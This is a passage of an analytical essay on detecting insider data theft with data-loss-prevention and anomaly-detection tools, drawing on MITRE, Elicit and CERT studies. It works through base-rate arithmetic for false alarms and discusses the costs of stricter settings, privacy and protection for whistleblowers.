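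In *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009) report that the pretend thieves handed over an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the ordinary users. The thieves ran more searches, downloaded whatever they could find on the topic and kept whole documents, while the ordinary users spent time organising what they took. The thieves also split the work into more sessions and tended to reach information indirectly, which the researchers interpreted as attempts to avoid monitoring.

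The averages do not show how much the two groups overlapped, and the summary gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Participants used a separate laptop, so their thefts were not mixed in with a normal week's work. In the real cases, Luo's alleged bulk copying looks like the pretend thieves' behaviour, while Ding's gradual note-taking looks more like that of the ordinary users.

A larger experiment in 2021 came closer to testing DLP itself. MITRE asked 150 employees to find sensitive information on a live company network and send it outside. It told some to imagine they were helping a government customer, and others that they were helping a competitor. A third group had the same malicious role as the second, plus expert knowledge of cyber attack and defence. Sensors recorded clipboard use, files, email, printing, web browsing and much else, and collected more than 10 terabytes of data.

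MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) concludes that DLP and anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal activity, were "not helpful for detecting insider risk". Its summary does not give the supporting numbers or name the products. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) offers an explanation. The logs recorded many of the ways employees removed data, but analysts struggled to tell malicious use from normal work, and many of the methods broke no rules.

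MITRE also tested whether the order of activities could help identify thieves. It generated 5,957,005 sequences, of which only 13 looked potentially useful. Those need testing on new data, because with so many candidates a few could easily look useful by chance. MITRE recommends looking for combinations of risky activities, in any order, and concentrating on how people search for and collect material before they send it anywhere. It advises against treating work outside office hours as a warning sign unless it is extreme.

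This advice is easier to follow for design documents than for source code. An engineer who gathers documents from several unfamiliar projects leaves a trail before uploading anything, but one like Li, whose job allegedly gave him access to the whole code base, may have nothing left to gather. As of 2026, MITRE was still working out which log entries best indicate exfiltration, according to its *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*.

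### Elicit: 16 days out of 19

Maloof and Stephens (2007) describe a trial that measured the detection and false-alarm rates of Elicit, the system in the 2009 article. Sensors on a large company's internal network collected traffic for 284 days, and the researchers extracted more than 91 million events from it, such as reading, printing and searching for documents. Elicit had 76 detectors for warning signs such as an unusual number of print jobs. It combined their alerts with information about each person's job, projects and colleagues to calculate a daily threat score between 0 and 1.

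A separate team acted out thefts based on real spy cases while the company worked as usual. The researchers running Elicit knew the month of each theft but not who had committed it. With the alarm set at a score of 0.5, Elicit flagged the thief on 16 of 19 days, a detection rate of 84 per cent. On 15 of those days it ranked the thief first or second among all users. It also wrongly flagged an average of 23 out of 1,548 people a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent.

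The 19 days came from six thefts by three people, so they are weaker evidence than 19 separate thefts would be. Elicit caught five of the six, four of them on the first day. It missed an employee who took software from an internal repository, because the researchers had built detectors for documents but none for that server. At an AI company, the same omission would leave source code unprotected unless somebody reviewed the repository logs.

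The researchers excluded two more thefts because one misconfigured computer's traffic had bypassed the sensors. Software on the computer could have recorded that activity. Elicit detected people gathering documents, but it did not monitor traffic to or from the internet, so the study did not test whether it could detect them sending the documents out.

Elicit's success and MITRE's later verdict on anomaly detection probably differ because the thieves were doing different things. Elicit's thieves collected material unrelated to their jobs, such as a system administrator looking for financial reports. In the 2021 experiment, the thieves and the ordinary users had the same task and differed only in whom they were working for and, in one group, in expertise. Ding and Li are closer to the thieves in the 2021 experiment, since their jobs gave them a reason to open the material they took or allegedly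 took.

### Simulated thieves in a real company's records

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a test on a larger dataset. Monitoring software on the computers of about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation recorded roughly 5.5 million actions a day. A team led by CERT added invented thefts to the records of real users. In the main scenario, three insiders worked together to steal intellectual property and start a company. The researchers ran their detectors on two months of data from 2012 before learning where the thefts had been added.

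In September the data contained 13 simulated insiders, who were active on 98 "user-days" (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). One detector had a 97 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen malicious user-day above a randomly chosen ordinary one. But its 500 most suspicious user-days included only 3 of the 98, and an analyst would have had to review 5,000 to find 72. Reviewing 5,000 a month means about 250 every working day, at an organisation with 5,500 people. This is still about 18 times better than reviewing 5,000 at random, which would have found four.

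A second detector scored lower on the ranking measure, at 81 per cent, but would have been far more useful to an analyst. The researchers designed it to find a leader who recruits colleagues to steal files, and it ignored people who did not fit this pattern. Its top 500 user-days included 43 of the 98, but its top 5,000 included only 48. A company that can review 25 results a day should judge a detector by its first few hundred results, because its analysts will not reach the rest.

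These results depend heavily on the thefts that CERT's team invented. Detectors that looked at file copying did well because the insiders copied files to removable drives. A detector that looked at web activity did poorly because the scenarios involved little of it, though it might have been the right one for Ding's uploads. Thirteen thieves among 5,500 people in one month is far more than a company should expect. With one thief behaving the same way, the top 500 results would have included about three malicious user-days. Senator and colleagues considered their system promising but not ready for use.

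### Why most alerts are false

Theft is so rare that even an accurate tool raises mostly false alarms. The share of alerts that are real follows from Bayes' theorem:

**P(theft | alert) = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)**

Here p is the share of events that are thefts, s is the detection rate (the share of thefts that trigger an alert) and f is the false-alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the share of events that are thefts and trigger an alert, and the bottom is the share of all events that trigger an alert.

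Suppose a company logs six million file events a day, as one Google program does, and exactly one of them is a theft. Suppose also that the tool detects 90 per cent of thefts and wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000. These rates are assumptions, and no published test has measured a DLP product's rates on this scale. The calculation is then:

- ps = 0.9 ÷ 6,000,000 = 0.00000015
- (1 − p)f ≈ 0.0001
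- P(theft | alert) ≈ 0.00000015 ÷ 0.00010015 ≈ 0.0015

The tool raises about 600 false alarms a day. Assuming one theft a day, roughly 0.15 per cent of its alerts are real. Detecting every theft would raise that share only to 0.17 per cent, but reducing the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would raise it to about 1.5 per cent. That rate of theft is a generous assumption. At one theft a month, only about one alert in 20,000 would be real.

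Stefan Axelsson, who worked on the test of four DLP systems, made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that it still holds. In one large security operation, about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts related to real attacks.

### What grouping events by person gains

A company can instead judge whether each person's activity over a whole day looks like theft. A company with 160,000 employees would then make 160,000 decisions instead of six million. At the same assumed rates, the tool would wrongly flag 16 people a day, and about 5 per cent of its alerts would be real, roughly 35 times the share for single events.

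Keeping the false-alarm rate that low is the hard part, because each person causes an average of 37.5 events a day. A tool that flags everyone with at least one suspicious event would still flag about 600 innocent people. Grouping helps when the tool uses the extra information. For example, it could raise an alert only if the same person triggers two suspicious events in a day. If false alarms occur independently and everyone is equally active, the chance of two for one person is

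**(37.5 × 0.0001)² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.000007,**

or about one innocent person a day in the whole company. Someone who uploaded 129 files, as Ding did on his first day, would almost certainly trigger the rule if the tool had a 90 per cent chance of recognising each file. Someone who took one file a day never would, unless the tool also kept a longer running total.

| Decision the tool makes | Decisions a day | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
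|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this event a theft? | 6,000,000 | 0.9 (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 (assumed) | 600 | 0.15% |
| Is this person stealing today? | 160,000 | 0.9 (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 (assumed) | 16 | 5% |
| Did this person trigger two suspicious events today? | 160,000 | Nearly 1 for someone who takes many files | 7 in a million (calculated) | About 1 | About half |
| Elicit's question, at the size of its trial | 1,548 | 0.84 (measured) | 0.015 (measured) | 23 | 3.5% |
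| Elicit's question, in a company of 160,000 | 160,000 | 0.84 (measured) | 0.015 (measured) | 2,400 | 0.035% |

Every row assumes one thief a day. The third row is too optimistic because false alarms are not independent. An engineer who moves a folder to a new laptop may trigger fifty at once. Elicit's measured false-alarm rate is 150 times the assumed one, and in a very large company it would produce a worse result than the single-event calculation. Its detectors could still be useful there if the company applied them to a small group, such as people who have resigned or those with access to model weights.

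Newer research software doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports detecting more than 94 per cent of threats with a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent, on artificial data that CERT generated for research. If a tool wrongly flagged 5 per cent of people each day, a company of 160,000 people would have 8,000 false alarms a day.

A much larger share of alerts can be correct when a tool starts from a promising lead. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations judged 80.1 per cent of 1,088 alerts to be correct. These alerts concerned attacks on computer systems, not copying by employees, and customers graded only some of them. The software also appears to look for further evidence around incidents that other alerts have already raised. Real attacks are much more common among those incidents than among all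 events, which would make more of its alerts correct. An insider-threat team can gain a similar advantage by starting with a resignation, a blocked transfer or a tip.

### What stricter settings cost

A company that fears losing its training methods may accept more false alarms to catch more thefts. Suppose a stricter setting raises the detection rate in the six-million-event example from 90 to 99 per cent, but flags one harmless event in 1,000. If there is one theft a day, the company would catch one extra theft every 11 days and have 5,400 more false alarms every day, or about 60,000 for each extra theft caught.

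If the tool blocks what it flags, each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. If each interruption lasted 15 minutes, an invented figure, the original 600 would take up 150 hours a day. That averages less than four seconds per person across 160,000 people, but the interruptions fall mostly on those who move files all day. NCC Group's *Beyond Data Loss Prevention* (2017) observes that some employees and departments see DLP as an obstacle or a delay. Some of them will work around it, as Samsung's staff did when they moved work to their phones.

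Defenders of these tools reply that blocking is only one option. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes how a payments company sets a separate policy for each use of AI, based on the data involved and how many false positives are acceptable. The software can block a request, remove the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the answer. Removing or replacing text works well for names and card numbers, but it would be less useful for an unreleased training method, because the secret is the whole idea rather than a few words.

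Security teams also reduce false alarms by adding exceptions to their rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that this suppression of alerts "accumulates and persists". An exception made for one project can remain after it ends and hide a later theft, so each exception should have an expiry date.

#### Investigating innocent people

False alarms also lead to investigations, and some groups of staff trigger far more false alarms than others. In Elicit's trial, non-technical administrative staff made up 10 per cent of users but 39 per cent of false alarms, because their work involves many documents from across the organisation. Over 250 working days, administrators would have been flagged about 15 times each on average, and other users two or three times. If managers learn about these alerts, an administrator can come under suspicion for doing their normal work.

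Maloof and Stephens argue that the false alarms are tolerable. Analysts using Elicit could see a person's past activity, job and projects, and quickly cleared people who had been flagged by mistake. Thefts by insiders also unfold over days or months, so a team may have ten cases to check in a day, while a team looking for network intruders might have thousands in an hour. They add that missing a spy can damage national security. This argument is weaker for an ordinary trade secret, but it has some force for model weights that could help someone build a weapon.

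Most of these checks can happen without the employee knowing. This spares people an unpleasant interview, but nobody outside the security team can tell how often it looks into innocent people or whether it treats some groups unfairly. A company could tell its staff each year how many reviews it ran, how many led to an interview and how many found a theft.

#### Privacy

Better detection generally requires more intrusive monitoring. MITRE found that most useful warning signs depend on data available only from the employee's computer. The software in the 2013 study recorded emails, instant messages and the web addresses people visited, and the researchers planned to analyse the messages' topics and emotional tone. In MITRE's 2009 experiment, the volunteers would not allow monitoring software on their own work laptops, so the researchers had to supply separate ones.

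A partial answer is to hide identities until there is a reason to reveal them. Elicit's researchers replaced names with pseudonyms and office numbers with floors, and still obtained the results above. A company could do the same and require a second person's approval before an analyst can see a name. It could also keep system administrators from browsing the records by default, since a DLP archive contains copies or descriptions of the files the company wants to protect. Pseudonyms protect people less in a small team, where a job title and a list of projects may identify someone immediately.

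#### Whistleblowers

An employee who sends internal documents to a lawyer or a regulator can look like a thief. The files are confidential, the employee may use a personal account, and the copying may come shortly before a resignation. US trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation. California's SB 53 also protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report serious dangers. A DLP tool can't determine whether a transfer is protected, and a stricter setting will flag more of these employees as well as more thieves.

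Defenders reply that legal protection for a report does not entitle someone to take a whole repository. It is less clear how much copying the law excuses. A company can reduce the risk of retaliation by offering a reporting channel that the security team does not monitor, and by having a lawyer independent of the employee's managers review any alert that may involve a report. Employees still have to trust the company to follow those rules, which will be hardest when the complaint concerns the executives who control the monitoring.
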